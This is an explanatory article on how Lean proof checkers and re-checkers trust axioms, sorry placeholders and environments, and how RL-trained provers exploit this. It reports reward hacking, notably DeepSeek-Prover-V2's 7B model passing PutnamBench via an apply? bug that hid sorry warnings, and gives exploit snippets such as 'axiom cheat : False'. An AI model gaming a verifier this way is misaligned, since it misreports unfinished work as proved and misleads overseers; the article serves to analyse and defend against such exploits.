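# Declared axioms, sorry placeholders and altered environments that proof re-checkers inherit

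## What a proof checker certifies and what it takes as given

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language and checking it mechanically. The user writes definitions, theorems and proofs, and the program checks that each proof derives its theorem from its starting points by fixed rules of logic. Isabelle, HOL4, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean are among the best known. Mathematicians use them on arguments too intricate for referees to check with confidence, and engineers use them to prove that a program meets its specification. AI developers also use them to train models, because they can grade formal proofs without a human reader.

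Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started in 2013, is the usual choice for that last purpose. Slides from Lean (2026) report that its mathematical library has more than 270,000 theorems by over 750 contributors. They also describe how, in 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze, who still had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his own theorems, challenged others to formalize it. A team under Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections, without fully understanding it.

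People can rely on a verdict like that because most of a proof assistant does not have to be correct. Authors leave much of what they mean unstated. For example, the text `1 + 1 = 2` does not specify what kind of numbers these are or which operation the plus sign stands for. Elaboration fills such gaps and produces a full term, an expression in a small core language where nothing is implicit. Proofs are elaborated too. Authors rarely write proof terms by hand; they call tactics, which are programs that construct the terms. Tactics are Lean code, and according to Lean's manual, an author can use a new one immediately after defining it. Elaboration is therefore large, changes from file to file, and may run code that the proof's author wrote.

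The kernel is the small part of the proof assistant that decides whether a proof is valid. It receives only finished terms, so a faulty tactic cannot get a wrong proof through unless the kernel accepts the term it produces. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book by the developer of an independent Lean checker, calls this design by its traditional name, the de Bruijn criterion. Under this criterion, a reader who trusts the small checker can believe a proof even if the search that found it had bugs. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) formalizes the core language with only six forms of expression: variables, universes (the types of types), named constants, function application, function abstraction and "for all".

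A term uses named constants to refer to earlier results, so it contains an earlier theorem's name but not the theorem itself. The kernel checks a proof against an environment, which is an ordered collection of definitions, theorems and axioms. When the kernel reaches a theorem's name, it looks the name up in the environment and uses the statement it finds there. In software, the environment is little more than a table that maps names to declarations.

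### The kernel's judgement

A kernel's verdict on a finished proof has the form

E ⊢ p : P

which reads "in environment E, term p has type P". Lean treats a proposition as a type and a proof of it as an object of that type, so checking a proof is the same computation as checking that a function returns a whole number. Carneiro's full version also carries a list of local variables and a count of universe parameters, and it defines typing as a special case of an equality relation. For a finished theorem the list of local variables is empty. E, however, never goes away. Carneiro's typing rules depend on it throughout, although the notation suppresses it, much as people do when they report that "Lean proved P".

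The value of the verdict therefore depends on how declarations enter the environment E. For a theorem, the kernel infers the type of the proof and compares it with the statement. If the two match, after any simplifications the logic allows, the kernel adds the theorem's name and statement to E. The kernel checks a definition in the same way, but also records an equation between its name and its body so that later proofs can unfold it.

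An axiom is a declaration that the system accepts as true without proof, so it has no body to check. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel confirms that the name is not already in use, that the universe parameters contain no duplicates, and that the stated type is a type and has no loose variables. It then adds the axiom to the environment, where the rule for looking up a constant treats axioms and theorems identically.

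### An axiom of False

Here is a complete Lean file with four declarations. It extends an example from the *Axioms* chapter of the Lean reference manual, which uses a similar axiom to prove that 2 = 5.

```lean
axiom cheat : False
theorem anything (P : Prop) : P := cheat.elim
theorem one_eq_two : 1 = 2 := anything (1 = 2)
theorem honest : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl
```

`False` is the proposition that has no proofs. Logic permits any conclusion at all from it, and `elim` is Lean's name for that step.

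The kernel checks the declarations in order. `cheat` is a new name, and `False` is a proposition and hence a type, so the axiom passes every test that applies to axioms. For `anything`, the kernel looks up `cheat`, finds that its type is `False`, applies the elimination step and infers that the term proves P for every proposition P, which matches the statement. For `one_eq_two`, it substitutes `1 = 2` for P and again finds a match. For `honest`, it computes both sides of the equation and gets the same number.

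All four declarations pass, and no step contains an error. The term `one_eq_two` does have the type 1 = 2 in an environment that contains `cheat`, so a kernel that rejected it would be faulty. No kernel can screen axioms for consistency in general, because no algorithm decides whether an arbitrary set of axioms is consistent. According to Lean's manual, whoever adds an axiom is responsible for that judgement.

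The verdict makes more sense as an implication. If a proof of P uses axioms A₁ to Aₙ, the kernel has established that A₁, …, Aₙ together imply P. For the file above, this is "if False, then 1 = 2", which is a valid theorem. The error arises only when someone reports "1 = 2" without stating the assumption.

### The three standard axioms

A blanket ban on axioms would not help much, because ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three of them:

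- `propext`, short for propositional extensionality, asserts that two propositions are equal if each implies the other. It lets a proof swap one statement for an equivalent one wherever it occurs.
- `Quot.sound` concerns quotients, the types that result from gluing together related elements of another type. It asserts that if a relation r holds between a and b, then a and b become the same element of the quotient. Under the relation "differs by a multiple of 5", for instance, 2 and 7 become equal.
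- `Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type has at least one element and yields an element, with no recipe for finding it. Lean derives the law of excluded middle (every proposition is either true or false) with its help.

The standard axioms are much better supported than `cheat`. Carneiro showed earlier that the logic of Lean 3, the previous version, is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent when any finite number of inaccessible cardinals (very large infinite sets that many set theorists are willing to assume) is added. Lean 4 added kernel features that affect the theory, and Carneiro notes that the old proof no longer applies directly. The case for the standard axioms is strong, but it too comes from outside the kernel, which accepts `propext` and `cheat` in the same way.

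### A basic axiom audit

An axiom audit searches everything a theorem depends on and lists the axioms it finds. Lean's command for this is `#print axioms`.

For `one_eq_two`, the search starts with the constants in the statement, equality and the natural numbers, and finds no axioms. It then follows the proof to `anything`, whose own proof refers to `False.elim`, which depends on no axioms, and to `cheat`, which is an axiom. The command therefore reports that `one_eq_two` depends on the axiom `cheat`. It reports no axioms for `honest`, even though that theorem is in the same file and environment. The audit also works on definitions. In an example from Lean's manual, the function `nextOdd` returns the next odd number with a proof that the answer is right. The audit lists `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, all of which come from the proof.

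Following the references matters because the axiom may be many files away from the theorem. A reader who saw only the third line of the example would find nothing suspicious in its short proof, which cites an earlier result. Unfinished proofs appear in the same list, under the name `sorryAx`.

The audit lists axiom names, which a person or a program still has to check. Lean's guidance on validating proofs is to confirm that only the three standard names appear. A custom axiom makes the theorem valid only relative to that axiom. Its name may be much less revealing than `cheat`, so anyone considering allowing it has to read what it states.

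In *A better Lean checker*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) classes `#print axioms`, the command behind this audit, as user-interface code that may have bugs. Thomas Zhu reports one in the same thread: in Lean 4.19.0, the search for axioms silently skipped any constant missing from the kernel's own environment. Zhu suggests that for an audit to be sound, the implication from the listed axioms to the theorem should have a proof that uses no axioms. Carneiro, also in the thread, considers the code correct as written, provided the environment is one that the kernel would have constructed.

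### Re-checkers

A kernel is software, so it can have bugs. Carneiro reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history, but that several were introduced when Lean 4 extended the kernel for speed. The possibility of such bugs is the main reason for re-checkers, which are programs that check finished proofs again outside the session that produced them. Three re-checkers come up often in discussions of Lean, and they protect against rather different things.

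lean4checker, which has come with Lean as `leanchecker` since version 4.28, reads the declarations that Lean stored on disk and runs them through the kernel again. It uses the official kernel, so it repeats any mistake in the kernel's logic. What it can catch is a declaration that reached the stored file without a proper check, whether through a bug in how Lean handles the kernel's state or through code that bypassed the kernel.

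Lean4Lean is Carneiro's kernel, written in Lean. It was the first complete checker for Lean 4 other than the official one, which is in C++, and it can check the whole mathematical library. Carneiro wrote it partly to prove theorems about the kernel, and for that purpose kept it close to the C++ code, which makes it less independent. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, a page on a public test bench for Lean kernels, describes it as "not really an independent implementation" and says it is likely to share some of the original's bugs.

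nanoda, by Chris Bailey, is an independent implementation in Rust. It works from an export file, a plain record of declarations that a program can read without any part of Lean. It is also fast: Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* gives 16 minutes for the mathematical library on four threads, where Lean4Lean takes 40.

In the example file shown in *nanoda lib*, nanoda's code repository, the operator lists the permitted axioms by name. The daily nanoda run on Lean's mathematical library uses such a list, which Hanson (2026) reproduces in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?*. With only the three standard axioms on the list, nanoda would stop at `cheat`, but only because the operator had not listed it. If the operator added it, the same correct checker would accept 1 = 2.

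Using independent checkers protects against bugs that the checkers do not share. *Type Checking in Lean 4* depicts several checkers as overlapping circles, where the user has to trust only the region common to all of them. The current Lean toolchain includes five kernels, and Lean's comparator tool can check a submission with several at once.

### How much another checker helps

A little arithmetic shows the limits of this. Take a bad submission, one whose conclusion nobody should accept, and give it to n checkers. With probability s it rests on a bad premise that all of them take as given, such as an invented axiom that no list excludes or a definition with a changed meaning. Every checker then accepts it, and does so correctly by its own rules. With probability 1 − s the premises are fine and the proof itself is wrong. In that case checker i accepts only because of a bug, with probability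 pᵢ. If the bugs strike independently, the probability that all n checkers accept is

s + (1 − s)(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ).

Adding checkers reduces the product but does not change s. The table shows how many of a million bad submissions get through, using invented numbers with every pᵢ set to 1 in 1,000.

| Checkers | s = 1 in 100 | s = 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,990 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 10,001 | 101 |
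| 3 | 10,000 | 100 |

In the first column, adding a second checker removes about 9% of the failures, and adding a third removes almost none. An axiom audit is meant to reduce s. Cutting s by a factor of 100 while using a single checker prevents far more failures than adding any number of checkers without reducing s. Once s is small, a second checker is well worth adding.

The assumption that checkers fail independently is generous. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, which AI had helped to produce. It passed both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' explanation that the official kernel skipped a check on certain inductive types. nanoda made that check, but an unrelated bug led it to accept the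 expression that the official kernel had never inspected. Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel because it had ported that part of the code. The July release notes from Lean (2026) therefore urge anyone who faces malicious proofs to update nanoda along with Lean.

The August release notes from Lean (2026) report more mixed results. One kernel bug allowed a proof of `False` that nanoda also accepted. The developers believe that Lean4Lean did not have this bug, although it is the less independent of the two checkers. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found another bug using the company's internal models. That bug led to two exploits, and nanoda caught both.

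So the product of the pᵢ is too low, especially when a person or model is searching for a proof that exploits two bugs at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a second checker errs in 1 of every 10 cases where the first has erred, instead of 1 in 1,000. With s at 1 in 10,000, two checkers would then accept about 200 bad submissions per million instead of 101. With s at 1 in 100, the count would rise only about 1%, from 10,001 to 10,099. Correlated bugs therefore make up a large share of the total only once problems with the premises are rare.

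### Acceptance as reward

Reinforcement learning raises s because it rewards acceptance. The model in training, or policy, writes a candidate proof. The harness, the software around it, runs and judges the proof and returns a reward, typically 1 if the checker accepts and 0 if not. The training algorithm then makes outputs like the successful ones more likely. The expected reward is the probability of a sound accepted proof plus the probability of an unsound accepted one, and the reward is the same for both. A policy might find a sound proof of a hard theorem only once in 10,000 attempts. If the harness rewards anything the kernel accepts, an attempt that opens with `axiom cheat : False` can earn the reward every time, on this theorem and on every other, so training needs only a few chance discoveries to build on. GasStationManager, a contributor to Rute's thread who wrote a proof-checking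 tool for such settings, wrote that "the proof checker defines the reward function". Rute adds that a great many random attempts and a model that learns to repeat whatever worked are enough for this kind of reward hacking, without any devious plan. So s is no longer a fixed property of the submissions, since training raises it for as long as bad premises are rewarded.

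## Sorry placeholders and proofs that were never finished

A policy does not need to invent an axiom like `cheat`, because Lean already includes one that proves everything. Its name is `sorryAx`, and it stands in for any missing proof. Lean's manual lists it with the standard axioms. Leaving out default values, its declaration is

```lean
axiom sorryAx (α : Sort u) (synthetic : Bool) : α
```

Given any type α, `sorryAx` returns an element of α. `Sort u` covers propositions as well as data types, so `sorryAx` can supply a proof of 1 = 2 or an unspecified natural number. The second argument, `synthetic`, is a Boolean flag that records where the placeholder came from and has no effect on the logic.

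The `sorryAx` axiom is a convenience that lets an author check that a main theorem follows from a set of lemmas before proving those lemmas. According to the manual, it should not appear in a finished proof, but the kernel does not enforce this. Isabelle's `sorry` serves the same purpose but works through an oracle.

### How a gap becomes a term

The kernel accepts only complete terms, so elaboration has to fill every gap with some term. The table shows three failed attempts to prove a false statement. In the third, `constructor` splits the statement into two goals and `rfl` proves only the first.

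| What the author writes | Proof term after elaboration | Message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `theorem a : 2 + 2 = 5 := by sorry` | `sorryAx (2 + 2 = 5) false` | Warning: the declaration uses `sorry` |
| `theorem b : 2 + 2 = 5 := by rfl` | `sorryAx (2 + 2 = 5) true` | Error: the tactic failed |
| `theorem c : 2 + 2 = 4 ∧ 2 + 2 = 5 := by constructor; rfl` | `⟨rfl, sorryAx (2 + 2 = 5) true⟩` | Error: unsolved goal |

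Recent versions also attach a tag with the source position, which the table omits. In all three cases Lean adds the theorem to the environment so that work on the rest of the file can continue, and later proofs can cite `a`, `b` or `c` like any other result.

The kernel accepts all of these terms, just as it accepted the proofs that used `cheat`, and so does a re-checker unless it has a permitted-axiom list that omits `sorryAx`. The warnings and errors in the last column don't reach the re-checker, because they are elaboration messages and not part of the declarations it reads.

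### Written and inserted placeholders

The author wrote the first `sorry`. Error recovery inserted the other two, which Lean calls synthetic. Lean's *Utilities for creating and recognizing sorry*, the documentation for the code that builds these terms, explains that a synthetic sorry tends to suppress further errors, and usually the sorry warning as well. Otherwise a single typing mistake could cause a long list of errors in everything that depends on it.

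The suppression is safe only if the original problem has already been reported. The documentation therefore requires any code that creates a synthetic sorry to ensure that an error message accompanies it. This is a convention among programmers, and a tactic that breaks it can leave a gap in a proof with no message.

Placeholders for data raise a smaller problem. Lean used to treat two `sorry` placeholders of the same type as the same object, so an author could "prove" that two unspecified numbers were equal. According to the release notes for version 4.16.0 (Lean, 2025), each written `sorry` is now distinct, so that proof fails. But if a function f from numbers to numbers has `sorry` as its whole body, Lean still accepts f(0) = f(1), because the body is the same unknown number for every input. An axiom audit of that equation reports `sorryAx` because the definition of f depends on it.

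### A theorem that cites an unfinished lemma

The sorry warning concerns one declaration at a time. When Lean adds a declaration, it searches that declaration's own terms for `sorryAx`. It does not open up the earlier results that the terms name. Here is a chain of three lemmas:

```lean
theorem base (n : Nat) : n + 1 ≤ n := by sorry
theorem middle : 1 ≤ 0 := base 0
theorem top : False := Nat.not_succ_le_zero 0 middle
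```

The term for `base` contains `sorryAx`, so Lean prints a warning for it. The term for `middle` is `base 0`, which refers to `base` by name but doesn't itself contain `sorryAx`, so Lean prints no warning. The term for `top` applies a proved library theorem, that no successor is at most zero, to `middle`. This term doesn't contain `sorryAx` either, so Lean prints no warning even though `top` is a proof of `False`.

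`#print axioms top` does find the problem. The search goes from `top` to the library theorem, which uses no axioms, and to `middle`, which leads to `base` and then to `sorryAx`. Running the same search on `middle` gives the same answer.

A harness that reads every message will find the warning for `base` if all three lemmas are in one file. But if `base` is in a file that Lean compiled earlier, a session that imports that file does not print the warning again, and `top` looks like a finished theorem.

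Benchmarks can accidentally give a policy an unproved theorem to cite. A benchmark usually states each problem as a theorem with `sorry` for its proof. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, point out that if this statement is in the environment while the policy is working, the policy can cite it instead of proving it. They recommend declaring open problems with `proof_wanted`, a keyword that makes Lean check that the statement is well formed and then leave it out of the environment. Even without this change, an axiom audit of the submission would catch the citation.

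### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 case

The best-documented case of a policy benefiting from a hidden `sorry` dates from spring 2025. At the end of April, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model for writing Lean proofs, in versions with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), reports that the larger version solved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems, and 49 of 658 problems in PutnamBench, which draws on the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

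DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used the all-or-nothing reward described in the previous section. All the reported experiments ran on Lean 4.9.0, in the same testing environment as the previous model's. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous model and did early work on this one, later explained that the old checker relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new one should be using the same mechanism. The harness sent each proof to an interactive Lean session, or REPL (read-eval-print loop), and counted it as correct if it produced no error and no sorry warning.

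The day after Jiang (2025) opened the thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* on the Lean community's forum, Wang Jingting noticed that the two Putnam proofs in the paper's appendix both used `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing of substance apart from that step. `apply?` is a tool for human authors that searches the library for results that fit the current goal and prints suggestions. If none of them finishes the goal, it fills the goal with a `sorry` so that the author can carry on working.

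One of the two is Putnam 2005 A4. The problem is to prove that, in an n × n matrix with entries ±1 and mutually orthogonal rows, any a × b block of ones satisfies ab ≤ n. The 7B model's proof rewrites ab as `Cardinal.toNat (a * b)`, calls `apply?` to show that this is at most `Cardinal.toNat n`, and converts back to n. This leaves the entire problem to `apply?`, and the proof never uses the orthogonality of the rows. The other Putnam proof, of 2007 B4, has the same pattern with a related lemma about cardinals.

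A third case appears in the miniF2F solutions that DeepSeek published. The problem, from the validation set, is to show that n non-negative numbers with product 1 have a sum of at least n. The natural route is the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which the model's proof states as an intermediate step and leaves to `apply?`.

### Where the warning went

On its own, a failed `apply?` still produced the sorry warning in Lean 4.9.0. An early guess in the thread was that the hundreds of suggestions from `apply?` had pushed the warning past some limit on messages. Auguste Poiroux checked and found that the REPL returned every message, and that the warning was simply not among them. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the cause to an interaction between two mistakes in the same proof:

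1. The proof mentions a universe level that appears nowhere in the theorem's statement. `Cardinal.toNat` does this easily, because cardinals exist at every universe level and nothing in the proof fixes which one. Lean does not allow it.
2. `apply?` finds nothing that finishes its goal and inserts a synthetic sorry. It logs no error, which breaks the convention.
3. Lean detects the stray universe level and raises an error. The message for that error includes the proof term, which contains a synthetic sorry, so Lean suppresses the message on the theory that an earlier one has covered the problem.
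4. The error still stops elaboration of the theorem. The next step would have sent the theorem to the kernel and issued the sorry warning, but Lean never gets there.

What comes back is a list of suggestions with no error and no sorry warning. There is also no theorem. A small example, adapted from one by Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, shows both halves:

```lean
theorem fake : False := by
  have := Type _
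  apply?
example : 1 = 2 := False.elim fake
```

Here `Type _` supplies the stray universe level. Lean 4.9.0 reports no problem with `fake`, but then rejects the last line because it finds nothing called `fake`.

Morrison classed this as a user-interface bug and not a soundness bug, because nobody could use the false theorem to prove anything else. Morrison held that anyone who builds an automatic grader is responsible for checking that the theorem is in the environment. Rute replied that Lean should provide a robust, easy-to-use grader, because otherwise people will not bother. Both seem right. The kernel behaved correctly throughout, but an ordinary-looking proof passed through the editor and the standard build without an error or warning, and few people would have thought to check whether the theorem was in the environment.

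By then, newer versions no longer had the bug. Lean 4.13.0 had moved the universe check later and improved error recovery, so the theorem enters the environment and the sorry warning appears. Zhu then found a variant, involving a recursive definition with `apply?` inside its type, that still produced no messages in the latest version at the time. Lean 4.20.0 fixed that variant. This is why Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the bug as affecting every version before 4.20.0, although the route that DeepSeek's model used worked only up to 4.12.0.

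The `#print axioms` bug from Lean 4.19.0, described in the previous section, was discovered while Zhu was debugging the miniF2F proof during the same investigation. It did not affect what the model did.

### Effects on the scores and on training

The effect on the main results was small. GasStationManager adapted the proof-checking tool SafeVerify to Lean 4.9.0 and ran it on the published miniF2F solutions, 217 from the test set and 222 from the validation set. Only the `apply?` proof failed, though one other needed a machine with more memory. The failed proof was in the validation set, so it doesn't change the 88.9% score on the test set.

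George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, checked the large model's 49 Putnam proofs with SafeVerify, and all of them passed. The count later fell to 47 of 657 because two of the formal statements were easier than the problems they were meant to express. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, the paper on a later prover, uses 47 as the score to beat. Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, had suspected that the PutnamBench proofs were nonsense and relied on an implicit `sorry` (InfoQ, 2025). That was true of the small model's printed proofs but not of the 49.

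The bug affected the small model's results more. The original paper credited it with 13 Putnam problems that the large model had not solved, bringing the combined total to 62. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", it noted that the small model frequently used `Cardinal.toNat` and a related lemma, and presented this as a technique for handling finite cardinalities. Zhu suspected that every such use exploited the same bug. DeepSeek revised the paper in July 2025. According to GasStationManager's summary in Jiang's thread, the paper now acknowledges that the 7B model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and adds that the large model's outputs do not show this behaviour.

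It is less certain which model wrote the bad miniF2F proof. As GasStationManager pointed out, the revision also removed that proof and lowered a count in a table of problems solved by the 671B model from 18 of 18 to 17 of 18, which suggests that the 671B model wrote it. However, according to the original table's caption, DeepSeek collected the validation results throughout a training process that also involved a 7B prover, so the proof may have come from that prover.

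There are no published figures for how often the exploit occurred, so its effect on training is harder to establish. The set-up would have favoured it, though. In each iteration the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, or 8,192 in all. If one attempt in 100,000 (an invented number) hit on the right combination by chance, the first success would be expected after about 12 iterations. DeepSeek trained the model with GRPO, a method that compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. In its standard form, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. One success among 32 attempts then scores about 5.5, whereas each success on a problem that the model solves half the time scores about 1. A lone fake proof of a hard problem is therefore reinforced unusually strongly. In an earlier stage, DeepSeek also trained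 on successful proofs directly, adding each newly verified proof to the data for the next round.

Xin had seen no `apply?` in the previous model's proofs, which is consistent with its use having arisen while DeepSeek was training the new one. Rute wondered why, in that case, the model did not use it everywhere, since it could "solve" anything. A likely reason is that `apply?` alone earned no reward, because the sorry warning appeared unless the same proof also contained a stray universe level. Only one of the 439 published miniF2F proofs had both, so the exploit was still rare when training stopped.

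### Which checks would have caught it

Participants in the two threads ran most of the obvious checks on Lean 4.9.0, some on the miniF2F proof and some on small examples like `fake`.

| Check | Result | Caught? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages from an interactive session | No error, no sorry warning | No |
| Standard build, with warnings set to count as failures | Success | No |
| lean4checker | Success | No |
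| `#print axioms` with the theorem's name | Unknown constant | Yes |
| Rob Lewis's autograder, a tool for marking students' work | Declaration not found | Yes |
| SafeVerify | Theorem not found | Yes |

The lean4checker tool runs everything through the kernel again, but Rute (2025) explains in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that it would not have caught the error on its own, because the bad theorem never reached the stored file. Zhu's test confirms this.

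A re-checker verifies that every declaration in a file is valid. A harness needs to verify that the file contains a valid declaration with the right name and statement. The first claim does not imply the second, because an empty file satisfies the first but not the second. More kernels would not have helped, because each would have received the same file without the theorem. The arithmetic in the previous section depends on the checkers receiving the theorem.

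`#print axioms` does catch the problem, but it does so by failing for lack of a theorem to start from, not by reporting `sorryAx`. A harness that only searched the output for `sorryAx` would therefore find nothing and could still accept the proof. Rute's definition of passing avoids this by requiring the command to print a result for the theorem, with no axioms beyond the standard three.

A newer version of Lean would also have worked. On 4.15.0 the same autograder finds the theorem and reports that its proof contains `sorry`. But an upgrade removes only bugs already found, while a check that the theorem exists works whatever the reason it is missing. Morrison gave another possible cause, a file that redefines the `theorem` command so that it does nothing.

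The Lean developers released comparator after this episode. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend it, but they cite the `apply?` bug as a problem it does not address because, they say, the bug operated "below the tactic layer". The tool's documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, suggests otherwise. The operator names the theorems to be proved, and comparator compares their statements in the submission with those in a trusted challenge file, audits the axioms in their proofs, and replays the submission through the kernel.

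Suppose someone submits the fake proof of Putnam 2005 A4 on Lean 4.9.0, with a compatible build of the tools. The submission compiles cleanly, but its environment contains no theorem called `putnam_2005_a4`, so there is no statement to compare or proof to audit. The documentation guarantees that after a successful run, each listed theorem in the submission proves the same statement as in the challenge file. A successful run here would violate that guarantee. From Lean 4.13.0 on, the theorem exists, and the audit finds `sorryAx` in its proof.

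Rute's claim about lean4checker holds, and the claim about comparator does not, at least if comparator works as documented. Running comparator on the three proofs would settle the matter, but neither the paper nor the documentation describes such a run. The paper is right in the narrower sense that comparator does nothing about the missing messages, so an author using an old version of Lean in an editor would still get no warning. But comparator checks the declarations that elaboration produces, not those messages, and the declaration that mattered here was missing. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, Lewis's autograder now uses comparator to verify its verdicts.

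## Axioms added by the author of a proof

`sorryAx` comes with Lean, but the `axiom` keyword lets any author add assumptions. An axiom can state a deep theorem from the literature, a convenient lemma or `False`. Lean prints a warning for `sorry` but not for a declared axiom, because declaring one is an ordinary use of the language. A file that opens with `axiom cheat : False` therefore compiles even when warnings count as failures.

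### From the source file to the re-checkers

Lean elaborates the line `axiom cheat : False` into a record with a name, a list of universe parameters (empty here) and a type, but no proof term. After the kernel accepts the record and Lean finishes compiling the file, Lean writes the new declarations to disk, including `cheat`, which is still marked as an axiom.

All the re-checkers start from those stored declarations. leanchecker passes `cheat` to the official kernel, which repeats its tests and accepts the axiom again. Lean4Lean reads the same stored file and applies the same rule in its own code. An export program copies the axiom's name, parameters and type into a plain file for nanoda, which accepts the axiom if the operator has permitted its name. The slides from Lean list another kernel in Rust, nanobruijn, and invite anyone to build more. Any new kernel that implemented Lean's logic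 faithfully would also accept `cheat`, because that logic has no rule for rejecting a well-formed axiom.

A kernel could not simply refuse declared axioms, because Lean's core library declares the three standard ones with the same keyword. Accepting `cheat` differs from a kernel soundness bug, which would let someone prove `False` without anything unusual appearing in an axiom audit. When a proof of `False` depends on `cheat`, the audit lists it, and the developers have nothing to patch.

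### When mathematicians accept an axiom

*Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) discusses what the Lean community should expect from someone who uses Lean to support a claim about a well-known problem. Rute says an axiom may be acceptable if, for example, it isolates an important earlier result that is too hard to verify in Lean. The kernel then checks the new argument in full, and readers accept the earlier result because of its published proof, as they would in a paper. But Rute also says that every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust.

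Doubts about individual axioms add up because the proof depends on all of them being right. If a reader is 95% sure of each of five axioms, and the doubts are independent, the reader should be only about 77% sure that all five hold.

Even when a published theorem is correct, its Lean version may not be. For example, the schoolbook identity n − 1 + 1 = n is false as an axiom about Lean's natural numbers, because subtraction there stops at zero. When n = 0, n − 1 is also 0, so the axiom becomes 1 = 0. It is therefore as strong as `cheat`, but most readers would overlook it.

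The mathematician Timothy Chow argues in the same thread that an average referee would struggle to confirm that a Lean theorem matches the one in a preprint, even with a cooperative author. Every axiom gives the referee another statement to match. Mistakes in axioms are also harder to notice, because people often discover that they have misstated a theorem when they try to prove it, and nobody has to prove an axiom. Trying to disprove the axiom can partly make up for this. The checkers from Ammanamanchi and colleagues try small values and look for contradictory hypotheses. Trying n = 0 would immediately show that the subtraction axiom is false, but a failed search is weaker evidence for an axiom about infinite-dimensional spaces.

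Authors can often avoid an axiom by making the assumption a hypothesis of the theorem, so that the statement becomes "if A, then P". Joseph Myers suggests in Rute's thread that Lean's mathematical library should formally state a few conjectures, including some that people use to prove conditional results. The library would define each conjecture as a proposition without assuming it is true, and a theorem could then take that proposition as a hypothesis.

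Stating the assumption as a hypothesis of the theorem, instead of as an axiom, lets every reader of the statement see it and prevents other theorems from using it by accident. However, each theorem in a long chain has to include the hypothesis, and an axiom audit no longer lists it, so a reader who checks only the audit can miss a false hypothesis. Lean's `variable` command makes a false hypothesis easier to miss because it can add hypotheses to a theorem from many lines above. Rute mentions inconsistent variables placed before a theorem as a simple way to make a worthless proof look believable.

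### Axioms in benchmark problems

Benchmark authors declare axioms too, and a solver can exploit an axiom it did not write. The main example is ProverBench, a set of 325 problems DeepSeek released with DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Fifteen come from the AIME, an American high-school competition, and the rest from textbooks and tutorials. In the Lean forum thread *ProverBench*, Rute (2025) asked what quality control DeepSeek had done. Within a day, Alex Meiburg replied that roughly a third of the dataset contained axioms.

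One of these problems concerns a linear function T from pairs of integers to integers, with T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5. The task is to prove that T(x, y) = 3x − 5y. The formal version begins

```lean
variable (T : ℤ × ℤ →+ ℤ)
axiom T10 : T (1, 0) = 3
```

A second axiom, `T01`, sets the value at (0, 1) to −5. The lemma to be proved comes last and states the formula for all integers x and y.

`variable` introduces an arbitrary T, so a later axiom that mentions T applies to every choice of T. `T10` therefore means that all such functions have the value 3 at (1, 0), though the problem's author presumably had one particular function in mind. The function that is zero everywhere is a counterexample. Eric Wieser used it to prove `False` in one line, since applying `T10` to it gives 0 = 3.

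The problem is unfair whichever axioms the harness permits. If it permits `T10` and `T01`, a solver can derive 0 = 3 and from that prove the lemma, or anything else. If it permits only the three standard axioms, the lemma can't be proved, because it then means that every T equals 3x − 5y, which the zero function also refutes. The two values have to become hypotheses about the same T as the conclusion. The proof is then short, since linearity gives T(x, y) = x·T(1, 0) + y·T(0, 1).

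Other axioms in ProverBench come from problems with several parts. Zhu noticed that the file for part (b) sometimes assumed the result of part (a) as an axiom. This does no logical harm if (a) is true and correctly formalized, but Sabbir Rahman pointed out that the authors could have added the result as a hypothesis instead.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues later ran their checkers on five Lean benchmarks in 13 released versions. They class 398 of the 4,833 findings as mechanically certified. Of these, 199 are axioms, all in ProverBench. If Meiburg's estimate that a third of ProverBench's problems are affected is about right, those problems have nearly two axioms each on average. CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, also has supporting declarations above its theorems, but these are definitions, and the checkers found no axioms there.

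The paper's name for this category is "Unsound Axiom", which is too strong. According to its appendix, the checker flags any user-defined axiom that asserts a proposition. It does not test whether the proposition is false. The example in the paper is in fact true. It asserts that for every real number a greater than −1,

−1 < −a / (1 + a).

The right-hand side equals 1/(1 + a) − 1, and 1/(1 + a) is positive, so the inequality holds. The 199 findings are therefore declared axioms, and far fewer of them could be false. This matters for the scores because a false axiom can make the whole problem trivial, while a true one saves the solver some work.

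Rute warned that DeepSeek's model might have "solved" some ProverBench problems by exploiting contradictory axioms. The thread contains no confirmed case of this, but it describes a closely related one from miniF2F, in a problem with a hypothesis about the fourth root of 11, written as 11 to the power 1/4. Lean evaluated 1/4 as natural-number division, which gives 0, so the hypothesis reduced to 1 = 1/5. Zhu found that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had proved the theorem by deriving a contradiction from this hypothesis. Kimina-Prover, a competing model, did not find the contradiction and left the problem unsolved. An axiom audit would not have flagged DeepSeek's proof, because the bad premise was in the theorem's statement.

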